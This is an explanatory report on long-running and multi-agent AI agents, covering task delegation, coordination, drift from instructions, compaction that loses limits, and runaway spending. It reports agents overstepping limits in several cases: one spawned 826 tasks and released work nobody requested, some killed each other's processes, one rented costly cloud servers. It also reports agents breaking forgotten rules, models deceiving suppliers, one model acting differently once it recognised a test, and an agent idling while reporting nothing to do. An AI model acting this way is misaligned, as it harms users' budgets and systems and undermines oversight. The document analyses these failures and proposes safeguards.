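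We can only infer how the agent came to create so many tasks. Cross suggests that it took the prompt as permission to do whatever seemed necessary, and blames the lack of a limit on recursion. But the article doesn't describe how the tasks were nested. Nine children per parent over three levels would make 819 tasks, which is close to 826, but one agent could also have created all 826 directly, in which case a depth limit would not have helped. A limit on the total number of tasks would have worked in either case. Cross also writes that no hard limits were in place. That may be true of the user's settings, but the run used version 0.144.0-alpha.4, so the optional token ceiling was probably available.

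All of this is hard to settle because logs are missing. Cross writes that the agent deleted most of them, but gives no evidence for this, and adds that about 2,550 older threads survived only as metadata. Even full logs might not have settled it. In June, ignatremizov complained in *Regression* that Codex had begun encrypting messages between parent and child agents, which removed the readable record of what each child had been told to do.

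### Did the instruction cover the work?

For the original request to authorise everything that followed, five premises would have to hold:

1. The user asked the agent to check an interface.
2. Checking the interface properly required examining the services behind it.
3. Finding a fault in those services required fixing it.
4. Fixing it required audits, certification and a release.
5. The agent could hand any of this work to child tasks, on any model, without asking.

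Cross reports the first, although the exact wording isn't public. Earlier messages or the project's instruction files might have asked for more, which would change the answer.

The second claim is partly true. If the login button fails, the OAuth code may be the cause, so reading that code is a sensible part of the check. Usage metering has a less obvious connection to the check.

The argument fails at the third premise. Validation produces a report. Someone who hires a surveyor to inspect a house hasn't ordered a new roof, even if the roof leaks. The agent can describe the fault and offer to fix it, which still serves the many users who would welcome a small repair. The fourth premise would fail even if the third held, because a release changes what other people use, and an external effect like that needs its own approval.

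The fifth premise is reasonable for a handful of tasks, since a user who allows subagents expects some delegation. But the user's choice of GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning was also a decision about cost, and the agent overrode it. Codex didn't require a confirmation, but that doesn't show that the user agreed. A child can't receive authority that its parent never had, so if the main agent wasn't entitled to release anything, none of the 826 children were.

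On the reported facts, the instruction covered some early tasks but not the implementation or release work. Every child may still have done what it was told. For example, an agent checking a login screen might ask a child to audit the login service, that child might ask another to harden it, and the third agent might ask a fourth to certify the result. Each assignment follows sensibly from the one before, so a reviewer would see the problem only by comparing the later assignments with the first instruction.

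### Putting the pieces back together

Even when every child does its own task well, the results may not fit together. The most visible failure is a clash between edits. Vaughan cites a test in which two subagents changed the same shared file, so the main agent needed an extra pass to reconcile their changes. The number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of agents, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs and eighty form 3,160. If each pair had a 1% chance of clashing, ten agents would average about half a clash and eighty about 32.

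Anthropic's August experiments found a decline of this kind. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game, submitting their work as pull requests (sets of edits proposed for the main program). With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few of them, often because the edits conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because their agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both edited shared files and merged most of their edits. The games were bad in every case, so a high merge rate shows that the pieces fitted together but is weak evidence that they were good.

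Agents often duplicate work because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another group asked to make something impressive, over half the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other first. Adding agents therefore adds less variety than adding people would. Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, describes a screen that shows six sessions as "working" while two of them build the same feature. A shared list of who is doing what would prevent most of this duplication, if the harness makes each agent claim a task before starting.

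Incompatible assumptions between subagents are the hardest problems to catch. Suppose one subagent changes a function so that it returns prices in cents, while another writes an invoice page that expects dollars. They edit different files, so the merging tool finds no conflict, and each agent's own tests pass. Nobody notices the error until a customer is billed a hundred times the right amount. Hall notes more generally that giving each agent its own copy of the files doesn't isolate the design or a shared database. The remedy is to settle shared decisions before splitting the work, then test the combined program.

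Assignments can also contradict each other outright. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. They assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began killing each other's processes and disabling each other's accounts. In 120 episodes per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A parent that checked its assignments against each other before sending them would have prevented the conflict for any of these models. (The section on unattended errors covers how cheating spreads from agent to agent.)

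### One agent or many?

Splitting a job among several agents nearly always uses more tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that it typically takes 3 to 10 times as many as a single agent would use on an equivalent task, because several agents need the same context, exchange messages and summarise their results for each other.

The gain in speed depends on how much of the job can run in parallel. If that share is *p* and there are *n* agents, the standard formula for parallel computing gives

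speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

With *p* at 80%, eight agents finish the job 3.3 times as fast as one, and adding more agents can never make it more than five times as fast. Vaughan estimates a similar speedup for Codex's Ultra mode, of two to four times, using 6 to 12 times the tokens. These estimates are rough because they draw on vendors' blogs. The speedup could justify the extra tokens for an urgent job, but not for work that can run overnight.

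People disagree more about whether many agents also produce better work, partly because the comparisons are rarely fair to the single agent. OpenAI reports that Ultra raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, from 88.8% to 91.9%, which is 28% fewer failures. But in Vaughan's example, three subagents raised the cost of a task from $0.65 to $2.35, and a single agent with the same $2.35 budget could have checked its work or tried again. Willison (2026), in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, got a much better game from Sol Ultra than from Claude Fable 5 with the same prompt, but both the model and the number of agents changed, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

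Anthropic's most favourable result for coordination comes from a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A group of 45 agents, which shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the independent agents were told to search only the core directories, and the group found about half of its flaws elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both was worthwhile. Both methods used many agents, so the experiment doesn't show how a single agent would have done with 27 million tokens.

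The test with the job candidates does compare one agent with several, and the single agent won easily. But that task is close to the worst case for splitting, because the answer depended on combining all the facts. Searching separate programs for flaws is close to the best case, because an agent that misses a flaw in one program doesn't spoil the search of another. Much of the apparent disagreement about splitting is about which of these two tasks a given job resembles.

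Practitioners mostly advise starting with one agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that teams choose arrangements because they sound sophisticated, and recommends the simplest one that could work. *Building an internal agent* says its author often thought subagents were necessary but found a more natural alternative each time, and eventually built them anyway out of interest. Hall allows agents that only read to work beside one that writes, but limits the number of writers to what the team can review. He also wouldn't split a single small edit among five agents, because the handoff can take more work than the edit.

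This advice may become outdated. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI expected developers to train models to cooperate instead of relying on prompts, as most systems did at the time. Sonnet 5's results in the game experiment suggest that coordination can improve from one model to the next. Anthropic concluded that coordination doesn't automatically follow from greater intelligence, and the tests partly support this, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged their work mainly by avoiding each other. Models released since August may do better.

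Splitting is still an easy choice for the forty contracts because the files are separate, each result fits on one line, and a person can check any row against its contract. Rewriting the office's purchasing policy would be a job for one agent because every paragraph depends on the others.

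## Drift: how an agent departs from its instruction

Drift happens when an agent gradually departs from its instruction or its limits without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose an agent has three months to renew forty supplier contracts, and the office manager has told it not to sign any contract for longer than a year. The agent could drift in four ways.

An agent's goal can change. It starts by comparing prices to get better terms, but by the second month it is looking for the lowest price and letting good contracts lapse. Its scope can grow, as it did in the run with 826 child tasks, so that after renewing the contracts it starts renegotiating the office lease. It can keep doing the right job but forget a limit, and sign a three-year contract. Or its effort can decline, until it resumes every morning, reports that nothing needs doing and pauses again with eleven contracts unsigned.

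A check for one kind of drift can miss the others. A manager who asks only whether the agent is still renewing contracts won't find out about the lease or the three-year signature.

### Replanning, mistakes and vague instructions

An agent that looks for another paper supplier because the first has closed is replanning, since it has changed its method for a good reason and kept the same goal. A borderline case comes from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a December 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 apiece, and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, after selling nothing and spending only $65 per business on advertising. This looks like idling, but the results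 alone can't confirm it. The goal was profit, and one business that did make two sales lost $503, so holding back may have been the better plan.

Emailing the wrong supplier once is a mistake, not drift. It is harder to classify a mistake that the agent writes down. If it misreads a price ceiling of $400 as $500 and saves the wrong figure, every later renewal will use $500, which from outside looks just like a forgotten limit. But nothing moved gradually, and rereading the notes won't help because the notes are wrong. It makes more sense to treat this as an error that lasts. (The section on unattended errors covers those.)

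An agent can also seem to drift because its instruction was vague from the start. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated trading game in which GPT-5-mini seemed to drift from its goal. The instruction hadn't stated that the budget included shares the agent already held. Once the researchers added this, the model followed the goal consistently. The clearer wording made little difference to most other models, so vagueness explains some apparent drift but probably not most of it.

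### How compaction loses limits

Yue blamed compaction for the OpenClaw agent's email deletions, and researchers have since measured how often compaction loses instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write original code. The rules were in the first message, so an agent retained them after compaction only if its summary repeated them. Agents were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

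GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. This difference probably explains some of the increase over a run, because the GPT models compacted more often and so wrote most of the late summaries.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A likely reason is that the product leaves traces in the agent's files, which the agent can reread, while an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" leaves none. A model writing a summary may also pick out what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the limits. The loss can go unnoticed in benchmark scores, which barely changed for the two models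 with million-token windows when compaction happened earlier and more often.

A missing limit does harm only if the agent then has a chance to do something the limit ruled out. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated jobs such as sorting a mailbox or coordinating a calendar. Across ten kinds of job, when a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 62% of runs with the limit missing and in none with the limit restored. In a separate comparison, agents violated the limits in 87% of runs when compaction left them out and in none when compaction kept them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these rates measure how often violations follow a loss, not how often limits are lost.

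In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) had models write the summaries themselves. Across seven models, one compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 30%. The rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. Compaction increased violations of local rules, such as a $100 spending limit, far more than violations of general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models mostly follow without being told. The quality of the summary mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen's summaries were very short, which made them more likely to omit a rule. Rules survived in 88% of 300-word summaries and 23% of 15-word ones.

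Agents also break rules that are still in their context. In the program-building runs, the agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, which is when rules could first have been lost.

A summary can also widen a task's scope by rewriting a limit instead of dropping it. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asked an agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the task as sending Leslie the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the note, including those Leslie hadn't asked for.

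### Fifty compactions

A simplified calculation shows how small losses add up. Suppose that a limit survives each compaction with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and that nothing restores it once it is gone. The chance that it survives 50 compactions is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So a summariser that keeps the limit in 98% of compactions still loses it in nearly two thirds of runs with 50 compactions. With four such limits, all four survive in under 2% of runs. An agent can also reach 50 compactions sooner than you would expect from the size of its context window. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that harnesses compact well before the window is full.

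Real losses are less regular. Salle and colleagues report averages that imply a rule had about a 69% chance of surviving the first compaction and a roughly 93% chance of surviving each of the next nine, both well below 98%.

If the limit is instead in a fixed file that the harness copies into the context after every compaction, the agent gets the original wording each time, however bad the summary is. The limit is then no more likely to be lost after the fiftieth compaction than after the first.

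Even unreliable rereading helps. Suppose that the harness leaves rereading to the agent, which does it after a random half of compactions. In a long run, the chance that the limit is in context at any given moment settles at

0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.98

The chance of at least one gap during 50 compactions is still about 39%, and one gap may be enough to lead to a three-year contract, so it is better for the harness to do the copying.

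Chen tested this remedy and found that reinserting the rule after compaction brought violations back to 0% and used about 47 tokens. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rules came as an ordinary user instruction, but caused no extra violations when the same rules were in the system message, which harnesses usually preserve.

The file protects only what somebody has put in it. If the office manager mentions on day nine that the cleaning contract has to wait, a person or a program has to add that to the file. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the file, because it could rewrite the limit by mistake.

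### Drifting with the instruction in view

An agent can drift even if its full instruction stays in its context. A language model continues the text it is given, and after a few hundred actions most of that text is the agent's own earlier output. The instruction may be one paragraph at the top, followed by hundreds of examples of the agent's behavior.

*Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, measured goal drift in the trading game that Menon and colleagues later used. The agent has one goal, such as maximising profit, while the messages it receives push it towards another, such as cutting emissions. All the models tested drifted to some extent. The study found evidence that the drift was partly due to agents copying earlier patterns more as the context got longer.

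Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, measuring drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that serve the goal − money in shares that oppose it) / total budget

An agent with $80,000 in the right shares and $20,000 in the wrong ones scores 0.2 for drift. The newer models stayed close to zero for all 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The newer models were then given GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps as their own history and continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, continued the bad trades. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the tests.

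Something similar could happen when a user switches to a better model halfway through a run, or when a child task receives its parent's whole history. But the newer models in this study date from 2025, and current models may be less affected.

The same game shows how a local subgoal can replace the original goal. In one version, the agent had to cut emissions until it passed a threshold and then maximise profit. After taking over a long history, most models recognised that the goal had changed. They put new money into profitable shares but kept their existing green ones, even though the instruction covered the whole budget. In the supplier case, the agent might stop comparing prices when told to but keep forty half-finished negotiations open.

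Agents sometimes break a limit because it conflicts with something the model has learned to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned constraints that went against security or privacy but tended to keep constraints that favored them. Violations tended to increase as the context grew, so an agent that respects a limit early in a long run may break it later. The study covered only three models and three pairs of values.

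### ReLiveGym: weeks of replayed events

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs that last two weeks to two months. The environment replays real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March to June 2026 in their original order. A simulated clock moves forward only when the agent waits, and the agent can't see anything from later dates. The researchers ran eight inexpensive models on each of eight tasks three to six times, with a fixed budget for each run.

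They also compared three ways of waking the agent. The agent either chose how long to sleep, wrote a program that woke it when something happened, or woke on a set schedule to which it could add alarms. The table gives the average scores of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the average cost of a run in brackets.

| Task | Chooses its sleep | Writes a watching program | Wakes on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
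| Send a daily digest of popular posts | 98.9 ($0.43) | 98.9 ($0.16) | 100.0 ($0.39) |
| Report three prices every hour | 68.2 ($6.31) | 73.9 ($0.01) | 99.4 ($6.96) |
| Record company filings | 10.0 ($0.14) | 76.2 ($0.99) | 61.4 ($1.10) |
| Keep a broker account in order | 76.2 ($0.67) | 49.4 ($0.36) | 68.3 ($0.74) |
| Warn of sudden price moves | 11.2 ($4.84) | 15.5 ($7.16) | 14.7 ($10.81) |
| Forecast the answers to 60 questions | 15.0 ($0.26) | 31.7 ($0.20) | 7.0 ($0.41) |
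| Notice when events settle a question | 20.0 ($1.20) | 17.6 ($2.78) | 17.1 ($3.27) |
| Pick posts that will become popular | 43.3 ($4.15) | 38.2 (some runs used up the budget) | 41.9 ($7.84) |

The first four rows give the percentage of work that was correct and on time. The other rows use harder measures. In the forecasting task, for example, always giving the average answer scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100.

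No wake-up method was best for every task, but letting agents choose when to wake was risky for routine work. On the filing and broker tasks, some agents skipped whole days. Spending more didn't reliably help, since cost and score were almost uncorrelated across all the combinations.

The clearest case of decaying effort came from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the daily digest. In one run it worked normally for the first week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. The harness discards old history when the context passes 60,000 tokens but always keeps the instruction, so the agent still had the order to deliver a digest every day when it overslept. Haiku averaged 42.4 on this task when it chose its own sleep, at $6.39 per run, and 95.6 when it ran on a schedule, at $8.07 per run.

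An agent can wake on schedule and still not do its task. One Qwen agent woke on time throughout its run but did nothing each time. Another decided to wait until comments on the posts had settled before notifying anyone, and failed to send the notifications it was supposed to send.

Some runs began with a bad routine and never corrected it. When the task was to pick popular posts, agents that chose their own sleep interval usually settled on one at the start, and its weekly median then changed by less than an hour. A Qwen3.7-plus run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. The slower agent could have seen within hours that its picks came too late, but it never changed its routine. This isn't strictly drift, because the agent never had a good routine to depart from, but the result is similar when a habit that suited the first week no longer suits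 the third.

Jin and colleagues found a partial remedy. They started three agents at once, accepted each day's work only from the one with the best record so far, and stopped the weaker ones early. On the popular-posts task, this raised Luna's score from 43.3 to 49.2 and Qwen's from 23.9 to 32.1 when the agents chose their own sleep. The method cost 1.61 times as much on average. It didn't consistently help with predicting price moves, where agents rarely got stuck in a bad routine.

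These cases show that lapses happen, but the study doesn't report how often. Results varied more between repeated runs of the same set-up than between models or ways of waking the agent. The researchers left out stronger models that would have cost too much to run for several weeks, so the best current agents may do considerably better.

### Thirty hours without a task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The instructions encouraged curiosity but set no task. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness prompted it to continue. Every hour, the harness cleared the context and restored the island but kept the agent's memory files.

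The agents built towers, invented sports and ran physics experiments, but some also spent time doing nothing. After building a spiral galaxy out of blocks, one wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, then answered each prompt to continue with a single dot. This isn't drift, because there was no task to neglect, but it shows that a continuation rule can keep an agent running while it does no work. A harness that only counts turns would record those dots as activity, while a check for actual work, like the one in Codex's goal mode, would catch them.

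The hourly resets gave each agent a fresh context, but the agent then filled it from the same memory files, so false beliefs could survive. One agent had recorded as a fact that a rock couldn't be placed, and the belief lasted until the agent happened to try again from a greater height. Agents rarely deleted anything from these files. In later tests with set goals, removing a false belief from them improved performance.

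### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending business. Every model had some runs that went off course, in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. The failures showed no clear link to when the context window filled up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

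Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and a simulated year, with 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, and scores the final bank balance. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three deceived suppliers, which the score doesn't penalise, so a high balance is evidence that a model kept working steadily, but not that it respected limits.

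Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the benchmark and treated bankrupt suppliers and customer complaints as parts of a test. It bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. This looks more like caution from believing it was being tested than like declining effort, and the model might place larger orders for a real shop.

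Two of the early findings no longer hold for newer models. The best ones no longer melt down during a simulated year, and Menon and colleagues found that the pressure that made every model drift in the first trading tests had almost no effect on the newer models they tried. The evidence on lost limits and inherited drift is more recent, but most of it comes from models that have since been replaced. GPT-5.4 lost fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex, so compaction may be improving too.

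### Which remedy works for which kind of drift?

| Remedy | The goal changes | The scope grows | The agent forgets a limit | Effort decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to a fresh session | Helps if the old history caused it | Little help if the extra tasks are in the handoff file | Harmful if the file lacks the limit | Helps with context anxiety, less with idling |
| Restated instruction | Helps partly | Helps if it states where the job ends | Works very well | Little help |
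| External plan | Helps if it lists the intended results | Works if the agent can't add to it | Helps only if the plan includes the limit | Helps if it sets dates |
| Periodic audit | Finds it | Finds it by comparing the work with the first instruction | Often too late | Finds it if the auditor counts results |

A reset counters drift that comes from the agent's own history, because it removes the examples the model was copying. How well the agent works afterwards depends largely on what replaces the history. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) compared two ways of cutting a context to a fifth of its size. Agents that kept a summary of observed facts completed 83% of tasks, about the same as with the full history. When the harness simply dropped old turns, agents completed fewer tasks and looked things up three times as often.

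Restating the instruction is the best remedy when an agent has forgotten a limit. It does little to prevent idling, since Haiku idled for three weeks with its instruction in context. It only partly helps when the goal has changed, since several of the trading agents still followed the old pattern even though they had the right goal in context throughout.

An external plan helps when an agent loses track of what it has done and what remains. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that compressing context can make agents less likely to commit to an action or to finish in the required form. A plan that lists tasks with dates shows what is due even if the compressed summary is poor. A person has to approve additions to the list to control scope, because an agent that can add its own tasks can follow its plan perfectly and still depart from its original instruction.

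An audit can find all four kinds of drift if the auditor has the original instruction and not just the agent's latest summary. In Haiku's run, a daily count of digests would have revealed the lapse on the eighth day. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* uses a small audit at each compaction, in which a separate judge compares the new summary with its sources and removes unsupported entries. That could have caught the rewritten movie request, but removing entries can't restore a limit that the summary left out.

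A weekly audit is too slow for actions that are hard to undo. If the agent signs a three-year contract on Tuesday, the auditor won't find it until Friday, when the office is already bound by it. The harness can prevent this by checking the length of every contract before it lets the agent sign.

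## Runaway resource use

Runaway use is spending that continues without matching progress or without permission. A large bill alone doesn't prove runaway use. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that network equipment maker Cisco gave one engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all of its old code within two years. That may be expensive, but Cisco wants the work and has agreed to pay for it. An agent that spends $30 overnight rereading an unchanged log file is a runaway, even though the amount is small.

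An agent can make progress on work the user didn't ask for, or do what it was told and make no progress. The run with 826 child tasks may have produced some useful code, but the user hadn't asked for most of it. An agent that checks every two minutes whether a test has finished is following its instructions without making progress. Permission is easier to check than progress, because the supervisor can set a limit in advance. Progress is hard to judge in research, where an agent may fail for nineteen hours and succeed in the twentieth. Until it succeeds, it looks much like an agent stuck in a loop, so the user has to decide beforehand how much failure to accept.

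### Why long contexts cost so much

Because the harness resends the whole context with every call, the cost of a run grows faster than its length. Suppose that every turn is a single call to the model and adds *c* tokens. The first turn reads *c* tokens, the second 2*c*, and the last of *n* turns reads *nc*. The total is

*c* + 2*c* + … + *nc* = *c* · *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context each turn and rereads the whole context every time, it reads 40.2 million tokens over 200 turns, although the context is only 400,000 tokens long at the end. The last 100 turns account for three quarters of the total. An agent can therefore become more expensive each turn while doing the same kind of work at the same pace.

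Caching lowers the price of this rereading. The provider stores the results of processing the text, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, only the new part needs full processing. Relux Works reports that 97.8% of the input tokens in its Codex logs came from the cache, and that OpenAI charges 10% of the normal price for cached input. At those rates, input tokens cost about 12% of the normal price on average.

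Compaction reduces the number of tokens instead. The table below assumes that the harness compacts every 50 turns, each summary is 10,000 tokens long, and input costs $5 per million tokens. It excludes the cost of output.

| Method | 200 turns | 400 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.2 million tokens, $201 | 160.4 million tokens, $802 |
| Caching only | 40.2 million tokens, $22 | 160.4 million tokens, $84 |
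| Compaction only | 12.0 million tokens, $60 | 24.7 million tokens, $123 |
| Both | 12.0 million tokens, $8 | 24.7 million tokens, $16 |

Caching alone makes the bill much smaller, but it still nearly quadruples when the run doubles in length, whereas with compaction it only doubles. However, compaction can lose limits the user set, and a new summary isn't in the cache, so processing it costs full price. The *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* on OpenAI's user forum lists repeated compactions, long threads and large instruction files among the things that can raise usage.

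Subscribers can't easily convert any of this into money. Codex shows them what percentage of their allowance they have used, but OpenAI doesn't publish the formula for calculating it. Relux Works first wrote that cached tokens appeared to count in full, then withdrew the claim because the rule it relied on applies to a different kind of limit.

### Waiting by checking again and again

An agent often has to wait for a test, a program or another agent. It can end its turn and let the harness wake it when the result arrives, so waiting uses no tokens. Or it can keep checking for the result, which is called polling, and reread its whole context each time, even if nothing has changed.

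Relux Works found an extreme case in its own logs. While an agent in Codex's goal mode waited for its child agents, the harness restarted it 173 times in 48 minutes, and the agent reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens each time. The restarts stopped only when the model's provider refused further requests.

A safeguard partly caused the problem. Goal mode stops a model that does no work in a turn, and it counted waiting as work only if the model had checked on a running process, so the model had to keep checking to keep its goal going. Codex had a sleep tool, but by default offered it only to GPT-6 Astra. Relux Works calculates that an hour of such waiting used between 83 and 188 million tokens, when half a million could have been enough.

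Across 3,808 sessions from July to September 2026, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of the firm's 59.2 billion input tokens. That is roughly 570 million tokens per goal-mode session, compared with 8 million for each of the others. These figures come from one team, and its logs aren't public. The team probably used goal mode for its longest jobs, so some of the difference is work that it wanted. The explanation of the cause is stronger evidence than the totals because it links to Codex's public code, where anyone can check it.

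Even checking much less often is expensive. An agent with a 300,000-token context that checks a test every two minutes for eight hours makes 240 checks and reads 72 million tokens. If input tokens cost $5 per million and cached ones a tenth of that, the checks cost $36 with everything cached. If the harness instead woke the agent once, when the test finished, the model would read 300,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50 even if the cache had expired.

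When a service can't send a notification, the harness can lengthen the gaps between checks, checking after 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes and then every half hour. Over eight hours, the agent makes 19 checks, reads 5.7 million tokens and learns the result at most half an hour late. An ordinary script that does the checking and calls the model only when something changes costs even less. In the ReLiveGym tests, such a script cut the cost of hourly price reports from several dollars per run to about a cent.

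### Retrying what can't succeed

A case in *AI risk and resilience*, which Google's security firm Mandiant published in September 2026, became widely known as a warning about retry loops. Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed financial company had an agent reconcile errors in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases directly. When the agent reached a corrupted blank value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted live transactions.

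Retrying makes sense when the cause of a failure is temporary, such as a busy server, but it cannot fix a corrupted record. The calls cost about $3.33 each, so a limit of 20 failed attempts per record would have ended the loop at about $67. Human supervision would have been a poor substitute for that limit, because the agent was making more than four calls a second and would have spent over $4,000 by the time someone stopped it after five minutes.

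Retry loops are harder to detect in agents than in ordinary programs. An ordinary program repeats the same request, but an agent usually rewrites its request after a failure, so each attempt looks new. The harness should therefore count failures per record or per goal instead of looking for identical calls. Retries can also multiply across layers. One broken record can cause 27 attempts if the harness tries each action three times, the subagent tries its task three times, and the main agent hands out the task three times.

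Churchill argues that the agent failed because nobody had told it when to stop, and that adversarial testing couldn't have found the problem because there was no attack. The first claim is convincing, but ordinary testing could well have found the problem with one corrupted record in a practice ledger. Churchill also recommends that such an agent only propose changes to the accounts. That would have protected the transactions but wouldn't have saved the $50,000, since the agent could have repeated its proposals just as fast.

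### Agents that keep each other busy

When one agent messages another, the recipient reads its whole context as well as the message. A 50-token question to an agent with a 500,000-token context therefore makes that agent read more than 500,000 tokens, and the answer makes the first agent read its own context again.

Two teams published accounts of such spending in November 2026. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that from 1 to 8 November, turns started by messages from other agents accounted for 57% of the team's spending on Claude. Turns started by people accounted for about 20%. The median turn started by another agent's message had a context of about 500,000 tokens. The agents exchanged about 7,800 messages in those eight days, some of them repetitive. If each message caused an agent to read a context of that size once, the messages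 led agents to read about 3.9 billion tokens.

These data come from one team at a company that makes software for running many agents. The 57% includes a lead agent assigning useful work to others, so it doesn't measure waste. The drop in finished work is better evidence that something had gone wrong. Changes merged into the main program fell from 33 a day to about 12, and the median time from first commit to merge rose from 1.1 hours to 13.6. The automatic tests took 11 minutes throughout. An internal review blamed the slowdown on agents waiting for permission from another agent and on a main branch that was frozen about 37% of the time. The team also lost time that week to a disk fault and a day of filming, so messaging may not explain the whole decline.

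From 11 November, SoluTerminal's agents used a lock to share machines instead of asking each other for access. A lock is a small program that admits one user at a time, and it works without any model having to read anything. But more structure isn't always better. The team had earlier built an elaborate system of roles and handoffs, which completed none of its 69 tasks in October, while agents working directly got 195 sets of changes merged.

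The other account, by rulestack, describes the 23-hour Claude Code turn that used 3.57 billion tokens, about 45 times the 79.8 million used in the team's median run. This account also relies on one team's data.

By the formula above, a subagent that is kept running for a long time reads a very large number of tokens. If its context grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, it needs only about 325 turns to read 106 million, the average for the long-lived subagents in that run. Three subagents that each did a third of the work in a fresh context would read about 36 million between them. Each new subagent would also have to read information the previous one already had, so the real saving would be smaller. The total of 3.57 billion tokens doesn't show how much of the reading came from messages, or whether the work was worth that many tokens.

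Messages can multiply the way child tasks do. If each message leads to an average of 0.9 further messages, a single message produces a chain of ten on average. Two agents that always acknowledge each other's acknowledgements will continue until something else stops them. A rule that agents reply only to questions would shorten these chains. Delivering messages in batches would reduce processing, because an agent needs to read its context only once for twenty messages that arrive together.

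### Cloud machines and other people's services

A token budget doesn't limit how much cloud computing an agent rents. In May 2026 an operator gave an agent full access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and asked it to index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the agent first asked DN42's volunteers to register it and mentioned a deadline the following week.

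According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent then chose to use five servers, each with 48 virtual processors, to scan the network "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". It applied its set-up template repeatedly, which created duplicate machines. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced this to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

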